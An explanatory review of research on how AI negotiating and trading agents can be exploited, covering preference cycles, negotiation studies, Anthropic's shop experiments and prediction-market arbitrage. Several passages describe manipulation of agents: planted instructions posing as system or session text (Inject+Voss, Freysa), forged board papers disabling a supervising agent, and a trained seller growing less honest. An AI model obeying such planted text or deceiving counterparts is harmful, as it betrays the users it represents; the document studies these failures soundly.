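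Position does not explain every cycle, though. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young report cycles beyond what noise would explain, and these remain after controlling for the order, wording and labels of the options. In a set of moral dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers found that a mixture of several rankings, each internally consistent, often predicted a model's choices better than one ranking with noise. The number of rankings needed varied widely. It was only one for Gemma 4 31B on the dilemmas but about three when the model judged jokes, and nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the dilemmas.

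*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that, when judging written answers, GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of testable cases, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%. A case is testable only if the first two choices determine what the third should be, so these rates look higher than they would on random sets of three answers.

None of these four studies measured how much a model would pay to swap one option for another. A cycle in a model's preferences among jokes or moral dilemmas suggests that a money pump might exist, but not how much it would earn. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites earlier work that did exploit models directly, with Dutch books in some cases and money pumps in others.

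### Can a next-word predictor be fully coherent?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that no amount of scale will remove these inconsistencies. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, then outputs the most likely one or draws one at random. When someone asks it how likely an event is, it outputs the number most likely to follow the question. Goldstein argues that this is different from working out how likely the event is.

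Take two events, A and B, that can't both happen, and a model whose training has left it split between three views:

| View | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent, but a model that outputs the most likely answer will follow the first view for A and B, putting them at 30% and 40%. For "A or B", it will answer 30%, because the second and third views both give that figure and together outweigh the first. With tickets that pay $100, it would buy A for $30 and B for $40, sell "A or B" for $30, and lose $40 whatever happened. A person with the same doubts would average the three views, getting 21% for A, 25% for B, and their sum, 46%, for "A or B".

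Preferences can be inconsistent in the same way. Suppose a model gives 40% weight to the ranking A > B > C and 20% each to B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 60% of the weight. This is the voting paradox, in which voters with consistent rankings produce a cyclic majority preference. The mixtures that Chawla, Thompson and Young found are of this kind. If Goldstein is right, competition cannot turn a language model into an expected-utility maximiser across separate conversations. He suggests that people could use money pumps to strip a hostile AI of its resources.

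His argument works only if the model is split, though, as in the example, where the leading view has less than half the weight. Goldstein thinks models will usually be uncertain in this way, because they learn from varied text and training discourages extreme predictions. Yet when Andrews and Sarkar put the same questions to GPT-OSS-120B five times, 95% of its answers were identical every time. That model's slight incoherence therefore mostly doesn't come from a split between rival answers.

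Choosing the most likely word doesn't rule out a consistent ranking either. Buchanan and Foster point out that when a model answers with a single token, its selection rule is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of choice, in which each option has a utility and some noise. If the model's internal score for each option doesn't depend on the alternative, picking the most likely answer never produces a cycle. How stable those scores are is an empirical question. Goldstein himself accepts that a model could be coherent within a single conversation, where it can see its earlier answers, and the experiments support this.

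In *Are language models rational?* (2024), Hofweber and colleagues instead read a model's beliefs from its internal word probabilities, and argue that norms of coherence apply to some models. Goldstein replies that these probabilities don't guide action in the way beliefs do. A bettor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because he trades at the prices the model quotes.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* notes that checking whether a set of probabilities is fully coherent is NP-complete, meaning that no known method stays fast in every case as the set grows. Any practical system, whether or not it is a language model, will therefore have some incoherence, though a bettor may also struggle to find it.

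### From possible profit to actual loss

Nobody could trade on the forecasts in Andrews and Sarkar's test, and a model that knew it was quoting prices to a stranger might have answered differently or declined. Even at the quoted prices, a bettor would have had to ask up to 14 questions and complete every trade in the set to make $2 on $1,000 of tickets from GPT-OSS-120B. Trading fees could easily exceed that. Some bets would also take years to settle. For forecasts of a single day's return ten years ahead, the average guaranteed profit was 0.8%, far less than a savings account would pay over those ten years.

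An agent that does trade can protect itself, if its prices are nearly coherent, by buying at a little less than it sells for, as dealers normally do. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* restates a result that such an agent is safe from a sure loss as long as some coherent set of prices fits between its buying and selling prices. A margin of one cent on either side would have exceeded the average sure profit against GPT-OSS-120B on 94 of the 100 stock-days, although the model's probabilities would stay as incoherent as before. Mistral Small 3.2 would need a gap of about 40 cents on a $1 ticket, and few people would want to trade on those terms.

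## How often do AI negotiators lose to opponents who try to exploit them?

A simulated negotiation is closer to real exploitation than a set of forecasts is, because the agent bargains over a price with an opponent who wants a different one. Researchers can then work out whether the agent should have walked away.

To do this, they give each side a reservation price, which *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines as the price at which a negotiator is indifferent between accepting an offer and walking away. Suppose a seller could get $60 for a bicycle elsewhere, and a buyer could find an equally good bicycle for $100. Any price between $60 and $100 leaves both better off than no deal. This range is the zone of possible agreement, and its width, $40, is the surplus the two sides divide. At $70, the buyer gets $30 of the surplus, or 75%.

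Suppose an item is worth $100 to the buyer and $60 to the seller. A buyer that pays $110 has made a losing deal, which is always a mistake because it would have done better to walk away. A buyer that pays $98 gains $2 but leaves 95% of the surplus to the seller. That may also be a mistake, or it may be the best deal a stubborn seller would have accepted.

### Losing deals

Against ordinary opponents, recent models rarely make losing deals. The 13 models in PieArena played business-school cases against one another, and each respected its walk-away value at least 95% of the time. This is partly because Zhu and colleagues chose the 13 from 326 models using entry tests, one of which checked whether a model reliably walked away when no acceptable deal existed.

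In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues gave another set of 13 models 600 negotiations each in which the buyer's limit was below the seller's. Twelve never agreed to a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus agreed to one.

Huang and colleagues tested what happens when the buyer uses a prepared trick. In their coffee bean game, the seller has ten beans and values them at $4 each, while the buyer has $30 and values them at $8 each. The zone of possible agreement is therefore $4 to $8 a bean. The researchers had a language model turn about 2,500 Wikipedia articles into roughly a dozen bargaining tactics each, for a total of about 30,000. One tactic, based on an article about Aboriginal Australians that mentions land lost to rising seas, was a speech telling the seller that it was stranded without cash while the water rose.

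GPT-5 made no losing deals in 1,000 ordinary games, but it made them in 0.5% of games against buyers with these stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash made them in 0.2% of such games. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, made them in 17.1%, sometimes giving up nearly everything it had.

GPT-5 would be unlikely to play 1,000 ordinary games without a loss if its true loss rate were above about 0.3%, so the stories probably made it worse. Huang and colleagues report no ordinary games for the other two sellers. Gemini's 0.2% could be its usual error rate, and some of Qwen's 17.1% could come from a small model's mistakes about what its beans are worth.

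How much a buyer could make from a 0.5% failure rate depends on whether the failures are spread evenly across the stories or concentrated in some of them. If they are spread evenly, the buyer gains little. Even if each losing game cost GPT-5 all ten beans, worth $40, its average loss would be 20 cents a game. Ordinary haggling can cost a seller far more, since a buyer with $30 who gets the price down from $6 to $5 can buy six beans instead of five, which cuts the seller's profit from $10 to $6. But if 0.5% of the stories work every time, there are about 150 such stories, and a buyer who found one could use it on every GPT-5 seller it met. The averages that Huang and colleagues report are consistent with either case.

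### The same offer in different words

Blunt demands such as "Take it or leave it!" often failed in the coffee bean game, but Huang and colleagues saw sellers accept the same low prices when the offer was part of a story. A seller that refuses $2 for a bean must value it at more than $2. If it then accepts $2 because the buyer calls the money a ransom, it is treating the bean as worth $2 or less. These answers are inconsistent because the bean and the money are the same and the seller has learned nothing new about either.

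In principle, the buyer could turn this into a money pump by using a story to buy a bean for $2, then offering in plain words to sell it back for $3.90, which a seller that values beans at $4 should accept. Huang and colleagues could not test this because the game did not let sellers buy beans back. They also don't report the loss rate for blunt demands, which would show how much the stories added. Some sellers may have lost because they believed a story's false claims.

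Huang and colleagues suspect that the stories worked because training had not prepared the models for them. The sellers coped well with textbook tactics, such as an extreme opening price or an appeal to authority, and sometimes named the tactic in their reasoning. If the researchers are right, the models resist familiar pressure because they have learned a response to each kind. A seller that compared every offer with $4 would not need a separate response to each tactic.

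Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of words from the effect of prices more cleanly. Their models bargained against a program that set its prices by a formula, while a language model put each move into words. The messages gave honest hints about how tough the opponent was in some versions and almost none in others, but the pricing formula was the same. All 13 models did worse with the hints, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of the surplus, even though such hints should help a good negotiator. The difference was statistically clear for nine of the models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents gave too much away to friendly opponents and reacted badly to pressure.

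A hint is information, so an agent can change its offer after receiving one without being inconsistent. These agents, however, would have earned more by ignoring the hints. Another experiment in the same study suggests a partial remedy. When the models bargained over real Amazon products and could see a typical price for each, all eleven that took part lost less because of the hints.

Sensitivity to wording mattered much less than general bargaining skill. The agents' average shares of the surplus ranged from 52% to 69%, excluding GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest share but also tied with Grok 4.20 for the largest loss to the hints, so an owner who chose the most profitable agent would have chosen one of the two most sensitive to wording.

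### The same offers in a different order

The AI shoppers in Magentic Marketplace mostly took whichever proposal arrived first, so their choices could change with the order of the offers, which is a form of inconsistency. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* cites this earlier work and puts the rate of accepting the first proposal at up to 93%. A seller could exploit this habit without lying or hiding any instructions. Suppose three restaurants offer the same meal for $10, $12 and $14. If the most expensive one answers first, a shopper with this habit pays $4 too much. Sellers who noticed would have a reason to compete on speed rather than price.

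An opponent can also control the order by splitting one large request into several small ones. *AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026) presents a game in which one model poses as a friendly salesperson or fundraiser and tries to get money out of another. The second model plays a savvy consumer who has just won $100 and wants to keep it. The game lasts at most ten turns, and a third model counts only payments that the consumer makes immediately and without conditions.

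Persuaders that collected three or more payments took 61% of the money on average, compared with 22% for those that made a single request. A consumer that would refuse to pay $60 at once but pays $20 three times is inconsistent, unless it learns something between payments that justifies paying more. However, the comparison partly selects for success, because a persuader can collect a third payment only if the first two attempts worked. The group with three or more payments therefore contains the easiest victims. To show that splitting the request causes the loss, Sakhawat and Sadab would have to assign the two tactics at random.

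All eight models in the study played both roles, and each defended its $100 in 35 games. GPT-5.2 kept all of it in 23 games, while Mixtral 8x7B, the weakest defender, did so in two. Models that were good at persuading were not reliably hard to persuade. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked first in persuasion and fifth in resistance, and GPT-5.2 ranked the reverse. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.33, but with only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive.

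If the link is weak, a model that can use a trick may not recognise it when someone else uses it, so developers would have to test resistance separately. The consumers that did best asked for proof, and those that flatly refused did slightly worse than average. Refusing may not have caused the losses, since a consumer under heavier pressure has more reason to refuse.

### Ordinary opponents who take almost everything

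Some buyers do so badly against an ordinary seller that a hostile one can hardly make things worse. Microsoft Research had four models negotiate purchases for a user who wanted to pay as little as possible. It scored each deal as

(buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit).

On this scale, 1 means the buyer got all of the surplus and 0 means the seller did. All four models scored at or near 0, although almost every negotiation ended in a deal. In the earlier bicycle example, the models would have paid close to $100.

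The seller was always Gemini 3 Flash. When Gemini 3 Flash was also the buyer, it too gave away nearly everything, even though Microsoft Research had set it to think harder than the seller, so a stronger opponent can't explain the result. The cause is probably the set-up, in which the seller always spoke first and asked for more than the buyer's limit. A buyer that haggles the price down and accepts as soon as it is acceptable will finish just inside its own limit.

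GPT-5.4 was among these buyers, but it took 53% of the surplus in Zhang and colleagues' test, where its opponent made concessions by a formula and the two sides took turns making the first offer. A model's share of the surplus is therefore weak evidence about the model unless the opponent and the rules stay the same.

Microsoft Research also scored how closely each agent followed the steps of a competent negotiator, such as checking the facts, opening with a favourable offer and conceding slowly. GPT-4.1 skipped most of these steps in 95% of its purchases, but the three newer models followed them in about 90% of theirs and still got poor prices. This looks like weak bargaining. It could also involve inconsistency, if the same buyer would have held out for a lower price after a lower opening demand. The seller never opened with a lower demand, so this wasn't tested.

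Microsoft Research then replaced the ordinary sellers with hostile ones. Some applied pressure or probed for information, and others used odd stories like those in the coffee bean game. The buyers more often refused to deal. When they made a deal, their scores stayed about as low as before, since they had almost no surplus left to lose.

Hostile opponents did more damage in a second task, arranging meetings. Each agent knew how much its user liked every free slot in the day, and the requester had exactly the opposite preferences. Against ordinary requesters, the agents did better than in the market but still got less than half of the available value on average. Against hostile requesters, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely refused, and their scores fell substantially. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that often refused. Microsoft Research suggests that agents find bad intentions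 harder to spot in a social request than in a sale.

A defensive prompt that told the agents to consult every available source and press for the best possible outcome for their users helped somewhat. It helped GPT-5.4 the most, raising its score by 0.21 in the calendar task and 0.12 in the market. In the bicycle sale, a gain of 0.12 would save the buyer $4.80 out of a possible $40. The prompt made little difference to GPT-4.1 in either task.

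### What works in a tournament

Negotiating agents can also lose by being too aggressive. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited people to write prompts for negotiating agents and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many entrants assumed a hard-nosed agent would do best. One agent had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), its opponents routinely walked away. It missed so many deals that it struggled to claim value for itself.

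Warm agents generally did better, especially if they also looked after their own interests. An agent called Therapist 2.0 had instructions to build rapport, then use what it learned by listening to get as much as possible out of the deal. It reached deals, claimed value for itself and left its opponents with a good impression. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it has little choice but to stay.

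The walkouts show that AI agents can resist an opponent who presses them openly. The tournament can't show whether warmth exploits an inconsistency, because it did not hold the offers fixed while varying the tone. If a seller accepts $50 from a friendly buyer but refuses $50 from a rude one, the tone has changed its choice. But a friendly agent may also learn what the other side wants and make better offers. For example, an employer might give a candidate an earlier start date in exchange for a lower salary, and both could be happier.

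Another strong entrant, Inject+Voss, sent its opponents text that looked like a system instruction and tricked them into revealing private information about the offers they would accept. It did especially well at claiming value. Making its opponents more consistent would not have protected them. If a buyer knows that a seller will take $60, it can offer $61 and refuse to move, and a perfectly consistent seller with no better alternative would accept.

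The entrants couldn't practise against the particular agents they would face. Miceli-Barone and colleagues let a seller do this by training it against one fixed buyer. Both started as the same small model, Qwen3-8B. In each round, the buyer and seller named a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's demand, they traded at the midpoint. Training adjusted the seller to increase its reward, which was its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal.

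With one of the two training methods, the seller became so effective that the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so buyers would, on average, have done better by refusing to trade. Under these rules, a buyer can pay more than its limit only by bidding above it, which contradicts the limit it accepted in its instructions. However, a model too weak to keep track of its limit would make the same error, and the researchers had switched off the buyer's step-by-step reasoning. The seller also became less honest after training, so false statements may have helped it too.

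This seller learned to exploit a weakness just by being rewarded for profit. Nobody told it to look for one, whereas the employees in Anthropic's Project Vend tricked the shopkeeper deliberately. The seller's success also shows why average losses against untrained opponents may understate the danger. Among ordinary models in the same study, the side that knew both limits usually got the worse price, but the trained seller used the same knowledge much better.

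### Losses to better negotiators

Agents also lose money when nobody is trying to trick them. In Anthropic's Project Deal, a broken bike sold for $38 or $65 depending on which model was selling it. Anthropic compared 161 items that sold at least twice across its four parallel markets. For the same item, the larger model, Opus, got $2.68 more than the smaller Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each gap is more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20.

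Some participants had asked their agents to haggle hard, which had no significant effect on whether their items sold or on how much they paid for other people's. These participants got about $6 more for the items they sold, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given Anthropic beforehand.

People with the weaker agent did not notice that they were worse off, and were about as satisfied with their deals as the others. Among people who had Opus in one mixed market and the weaker model in the other, 17 preferred Opus and 11 preferred the weaker model, a split that chance alone would often produce. So even a loss of more than a tenth may create little pressure to switch agents, at least for people who trade a few cheap items and never see what another agent would have got.

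Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up from September, had agents trade books on behalf of employees. Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. The agents traded well but knew too little about the people they represented, so they could get a good deal on the wrong book. After a five-minute chat, an agent agreed with its owner about which of two books was better 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

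The MIT tournament seems to contradict this, since its entrants competed by writing prompts and the prompts made a large difference. But the entrants had time to test and refine their prompts in practice negotiations, while Project Deal's participants mentioned their preferred style in an interview of less than ten minutes. A carefully tested plan may have much more effect than a casual request to be tough. The tournament's winner, NegoMate, had its agent work out its goals and walk-away limits before every negotiation.

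*The Automated but Risky Game* found that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more in retail negotiations than they did when both sides had equally capable agents, according to Stanford HAI. In a much bigger mistake, one agent in the study paid $900 for an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, although its user wanted to spend $500. The agent may have treated the discount as a success in itself. If it would have turned down a phone with an ordinary price of $900, then presenting the price as a discount exploited an inconsistency, but this example alone doesn't show whether it would have.

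*PieArena* tested GPT-5 against business-school students who were finishing a negotiation course. When they negotiated the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus. In a job negotiation with seven issues, the students took 53.8%, a lead that could be due to chance. When the models played each other, those that lied more than their opponents tended to get a somewhat larger share, so some of what looks like bargaining skill may be lying.

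Agents can waste value without either side exploiting the other. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, the agents closed 98.9% of deals but took about three rounds, while an ideal negotiator would need a little over one. After subtracting the value lost to delay, the agents kept 66% of the possible value, compared with 96% for the ideal negotiator.

Differences in bargaining skill compound when agents must cover running costs from their earnings. Zhang and colleagues gave seven models $100 each and had them make a series of deals while paying those costs. Five never went bankrupt and finished with between $380 and $443 on average. GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of its sessions. A market like this would drive it out quickly, but mainly because it bargains badly. In the basic version of the test, it took 19% of the surplus, less than the 27% earned by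 a rule that conceded 1% of its remaining bargaining room with each offer.

More evidence is coming. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports a comparison of five leading models from December but doesn't name the models or the winner.

The table groups the measured losses by cause: inconsistency, weak bargaining, false information and hidden instructions. Most of the larger losses come from weak bargaining. When inconsistency contributes to a loss, another cause often does too.

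| Study | Opponent | Loss | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Buyer with an odd story | Losing deals in 0.2% of games (Gemini 2.5 Flash), 0.5% (GPT-5) and 17.1% (Qwen3-4B) | Inconsistency and false information |
| Zhang and colleagues | Program whose messages give hints | 0.9 to 6.3 points of the surplus | Inconsistency and weak bargaining |
| Magentic Marketplace | Whichever seller answers first | First proposal accepted up to 93% of the time; cost depends on the other offers | Inconsistency |
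| Sakhawat and Sadab | Salesperson or fundraiser | Some money lost in 34% (GPT-5.2) to 94% (Mixtral 8x7B) of games | False information, possibly inconsistency |
| Microsoft Research | Ordinary or hostile seller | Nearly all of the surplus | Weak bargaining |
| Microsoft Research | Hostile meeting requester | Substantial fall in score for three of four models | Mixed |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Other entrants' agents | No overall rate | Weak bargaining and hidden instructions |
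| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Seller trained against the buyer | Average price above the buyer's limit | Weak bargaining and false information, possibly inconsistency |
| Anthropic, Project Deal | Ordinary buyers and sellers | Haiku got $2.68 less as seller and paid $2.45 more as buyer than Opus | Weak bargaining |
| Stanford HAI | Stronger seller | Price about 2% higher | Weak bargaining |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5, against students | Students got 39.7% of the surplus in a price haggle | Weak bargaining |
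| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* | Another agent, not hostile | 34% of the possible value, mostly through delay | Weak bargaining |

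## What losses have been recorded in real markets and businesses?

Few businesses publish what their AI agents lose. The fullest account comes from a shop in Anthropic's office, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in 2025 under the name Claudius. It was instructed to make a profit, and it chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. The customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed trying to outwit it.

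The shop lost money, much of it without any trickery by customers. Claudius's failures in these cases were closest to weak bargaining. When employees started ordering tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold some at a loss. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in the shop's value to a large purchase of metal cubes. Another customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also charged $3 for a Coke Zero beside a fridge where employees could take one for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

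The discounts look more like inconsistency, because Claudius lowered prices it had already quoted even though neither the goods nor their cost had changed. Employees talked it into issuing discount codes, which many others then used to get the lower prices. A few people got things for free, including a tungsten cube.

Claudius seems to have been inconsistent, because it gave better prices to people who pressed for them and resumed offering discount codes days after announcing their end. An agent that was consistent but had the wrong goal might instead have given every customer the same generous discount. Claudius may also have had the wrong goal, as Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful led it to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Anthropic doesn't divide the shop's losses by cause, so it's unclear how much came from the discounts and how much from the cubes.

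### What the repairs changed

For the second phase, Anthropic made many changes at once. It moved Claudius to newer models, first Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and added a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links that let the shop collect money before ordering. Anthropic considers requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them one of the most effective changes. Prices rose, quoted delivery times got longer, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

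Anthropic also gave Claudius a supervisor, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved about eight lenient requests for each one it refused, refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. The fall in discounts overstates how much the supervisor saved, because the shop loses the whole price on a refund but only part of it on a discount. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money despite Seymour, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

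Some of the improvement may also have come from the customers, Anthropic's employees, who had begun to tire of pressing for deals and had moved on to other tricks.

- One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a colleague's suggested name for the new supervisor. Claudius believed it, then confused naming the supervisor with choosing one, and announced that the colleague was now chief executive.
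- Another proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January. Both agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

The first trick relied on false information and the second on Claudius's ignorance of the law, so making Claudius more consistent would not have prevented either. After the repairs, Claudius handled honest customers fairly well, but Anthropic had added no new defences against deliberate manipulation.

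### The newsroom test

In November 2025, Anthropic let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try both versions of the shop. The first version initially refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions", according to Futurism. It later approved the purchase of a PlayStation for "marketing purposes" and gave it away. This looks like a plain reversal, since only the argument for buying the console had changed. A marketing benefit could justify a purchase, but a shop that is giving away its stock has little to gain from more customers.

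Other losses came from false claims. One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius declared a day of free goods. Another reporter cited a fake company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. By around that time the shop was more than $1,000 in the red, according to To Vima.

The second version, with Seymour in charge, rejected price cuts for a while. The forged board papers that defeated it also claimed to suspend Seymour's power to approve decisions. Claudius told Seymour, who accepted the suspension after some discussion. A supervisor that can only read the same documents as the agent it supervises adds little protection against forgery. Someone outside the chat could have checked the papers by asking whether the board had met.

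A commercial agent would probably fail less easily than the one in the newsroom. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing team, said that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions customers use. The reporters were also playing for fun, and few thieves would send 140 messages to get free snacks.

### Agents with wallets and trading accounts

Agents that control cryptocurrency have lost larger sums, but inconsistency doesn't seem to be the main reason. In March 2025, an intruder got into the control panel of AIXBT, an agent that posts about crypto markets, and made it send about 55 ether, then worth roughly $100,000. This loss falls outside the four kinds because it came from stolen access, and a perfectly consistent agent would also have sent the money.

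In a public game in late 2024, players paid to send messages to Freysa, an AI agent with orders never to release its prize fund. After hundreds of failed attempts, one player won about $47,000 by combining planted instructions with false information. The player made the message look like the start of a new session and wrote that Freysa's payment function was for receiving money.

Some trading agents have lost money without anyone tricking them. In the Alpha Arena contest of October and November 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost more than half of their $10,000. Bad forecasts, trading fees and borrowed money are enough to explain such losses. Blaming inconsistency would require evidence that other traders found a pattern in the models' orders and traded against it.

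### A pricing program that two traders pumped

The best-documented case of that kind predates language models. In 2007, the Norwegian day traders Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby independently noticed a flaw in a program that the broker Timber Hill ran on the Oslo stock exchange. The program was a market maker, meaning that all day it offered to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, aiming to earn the difference.

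After each trade, the program moved both prices by the same amount, regardless of how many shares had changed hands (Supreme Court of Norway, 2012). Buying ten shares therefore raised the price as much as buying a thousand. The traders bought a large block, made a series of small purchases to raise the price, and sold everything back to the program.

Suppose the program buys at 99 kroner and sells at 101, and moves both prices by 1 krone after every trade.

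| Trader's move | Price per share | Program then buys at | Program then sells at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 1,000 | 101 | 100 | 102 |
| Buys 10 | 102 | 101 | 103 |
| Buys 10 | 103 | 102 | 104 |
| Buys 10 | 104 | 103 | 105 |
| Buys 10 | 105 | 104 | 106 |
| Sells 1,000 | 104 | 103 | 105 |
| Sells 40 | 103 | 102 | 104 |

The trader pays 105,140 kroner and gets back 108,120, a profit of 2,980. The small purchases together lose 20 kroner, but they raise the program's buying price from 100 kroner to 104, so the trader sells the large block for 3 kroner a share more than it cost. The program ends up with the same shares and less money, so this is a money pump in the strict sense. In practice, the traders often had to sell the block back in several pieces, and the price fell with each sale.

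The program was inconsistent because its prices depended on how a buyer divided an order. Forty shares bought at once would have raised the price by 1 krone, but the same forty bought in four lots raised it by 4. If the program had moved its prices by 1 krone for every 1,000 shares, buying the 1,040 shares would have raised its buying price only from 99 to 100.04, and the trader would have lost nearly a krone on each share in the block.

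The scheme required thinly traded shares, so that other people's orders wouldn't disturb the price, and it had to be over within minutes. Even then the traders sometimes lost money. Prosecutors counted 72 instances between November 2007 and March 2008. One trader made 243,000 kroner before fees and the other 156,442, a combined average of about 5,500 kroner per instance. The flaw was easy to find. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, as Information Age reported.

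An Oslo court convicted both men of market manipulation in 2010, gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days, and ordered them to hand over 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them in 2011, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in May 2012 by three votes to two. All five judges agreed that the trades fell within the wording of the ban on manipulation. The majority acquitted, with some doubt, partly because the men were small traders who acted openly and did little harm to the wider market. A larger operation might be convicted, and the risk of prosecution makes exploitation less attractive even where an agent's weakness is obvious.

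The judges also disagreed about how the case bears on competition. The majority credited the traders with removing an inefficiency, since Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices in this way. Selection pressure led to a fix here, but the majority also remarked that a firm may reasonably leave such a flaw in place if fixing it would cost more than the losses. Judge Tønder, dissenting, pointed out that a human trader who dealt like this would soon notice the constant losses. The program could not correct itself, so the losses continued for months until the people responsible for it found out, although the exchange's alarms had been going off since December.

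In a Financial Times interview reprinted in AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, Larsen said he was still beating trading programs, even after one firm had repaired its own. He had recently bought cheap shares from the bank UBS because it had forgotten to set a minimum price on one of its programs. UBS asked him to reverse the trade, and he declined.

An exploiter today might not need to notice the flaw himself. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) studies markets in which a trade's effect on the price is not proportional to its size, as with Timber Hill's program. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for successful actions, to train a trading algorithm to manipulate the price, using a limited sample of simulated trades. An algorithm rewarded only for profit may learn to manipulate prices even if its owner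 never intended it.

### How quickly traders find inconsistent prices

In prediction markets, many people search for inconsistent prices at once. On Polymarket, the largest blockchain-based prediction market, people trade tickets that pay $1 if a stated event happens. If exactly one of three candidates will win an election, a set of one ticket on each candidate will pay $1. If the set costs 97 cents, anyone who buys it locks in a profit of 3 cents.

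Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated that arbitrageurs made about $39.6 million on Polymarket in the year to April 2025. About $10.6 million came from inconsistent "yes" and "no" prices within individual questions, and about $29 million from inconsistent prices across the outcomes of individual events. The most successful account made $2.0 million from 4,049 transactions, and several of the top accounts traded so often that they were probably automated.

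Only about $95,000 came from prices that conflicted across separate markets, such as one on who would win an election and another on the margin. Logical links between markets are much harder to find. The researchers used a language model to help check 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US election and confirmed 13 that an arbitrageur could have used. Most of the opportunities in those pairs arose when little money was on offer, so the small total may reflect a lack of good opportunities as well as the difficulty of the search. Still, an agent that posted prices on Polymarket could expect opponents to check simple sums of its prices far more thoroughly than the logical links between its prices in separate markets.

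The estimate of $39.6 million may be too high. Saguillo and colleagues treated purchases within about an hour of each other as parts of one trade and did not require traders to cover unlikely outcomes, so they may have counted some ordinary bets as arbitrage. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, counted only trades with a clear way of securing the profit, such as buying a full set of tickets within ten minutes. They found $291,424 for the same year.

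They also left out arbitrage between "yes" and "no" on a single question. On Polymarket, an offer to buy "yes" at 60 cents is also an offer to sell "no" at 40, so the two prices should always match. In a week of data with 308 million messages, they found only 20 mismatches, each apparently a glitch in the data feed. Leaving out this kind of arbitrage explains only part of the gap between the two estimates, because the earlier one still includes $29 million without it, about a hundred times their figure.

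Gebele and colleagues timed how long price inconsistencies lasted in April and May 2026. Those they saw both open and close typically closed within about 16 seconds. But 59% of all the inconsistencies lasted at least 50 minutes, longer than their method could time exactly. Traders evidently remove some inconsistencies almost at once and leave others alone.

The difference seems to depend on how soon a trader gets paid. In the three-candidate example, "no" tickets on all three must pay $2 in total, because two of the candidates will lose. A trader who buys that set for $1.95 can exchange it on Polymarket for $2 immediately and use the money again. A set of "yes" tickets can't be exchanged this way, so a trader who buys that set for 97 cents may have to wait until the election to get the dollar. If the election is six months away, the return is about 3%, which the trader might get from a bank.

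The order-book data fit this explanation. Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 profitable gaps on the side without an exchange and only 36 on the side with one. Across their whole study, which covered more than the single year above, trades that used the exchange made 97% of the profit. Competition seems to have reduced that profit. The typical gain per exchange fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to about 8 cents by early 2026, though changes in the markets may have contributed.

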